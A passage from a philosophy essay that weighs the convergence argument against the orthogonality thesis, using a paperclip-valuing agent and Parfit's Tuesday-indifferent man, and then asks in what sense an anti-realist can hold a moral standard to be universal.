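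A supporter of convergence could add that the agent can't be certain that suffering doesn't matter. If nothing matters, it loses nothing by helping, so it should act as if suffering matters. But this assumes that the agent wants to do whatever matters. It may also give some credence to the view that paperclips matter, and if they do, helping could mean giving up something that matters.

The orthogonality thesis seems more plausible, because it is true if even one agent of this kind is possible, while the convergence argument generalises from a human reaction to every conscious mind. The thesis doesn't refute universal validity, however. Bostrom discusses Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man can plan brilliantly, but Parfit thinks he is irrational. An agent that cares only about paperclips might be irrational in the same way.

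Whether morality binds every rational agent therefore depends partly on what "rational" means. If it means skill in pursuing goals, there could be rational agents that no moral argument would move. If it includes caring about everyone's welfare, every rational agent will do so, but only by definition, and Dan can then ask why he should be rational in that sense.

### What an anti-realist can mean by "universal"

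Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. An anti-realist could still accept the expected-welfare definition as her own standard and call it universal. A doctor can truthfully tell Dan that smoking is unhealthy even if he doesn't care about his health. Similarly, she can assess everyone's conduct by her own standard, including that of Dan, a slave owner and a machine that makes paperclips, even if they don't accept it.

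This isn't relativism, because she doesn't think slavery was right for people who approved of it. She can even say it would have been wrong if everyone, including her, had approved. She judges that imaginary world by her present standard, and universal approval would not have removed the slaves' suffering.

But she can't say that Dan has overlooked a fact or reasoned badly merely because he doesn't share her standard. A Kantian can also apply his own standard to everyone, so universality in this sense gives no reason to prefer the expected-welfare definition to its rivals. She can argue with the Kantian from cases and principles they both accept. If Dan cares about nobody but himself, she can only show him what he would gain by helping or lose by refusing, as Sidgwick proposed for the stubborn egoist.
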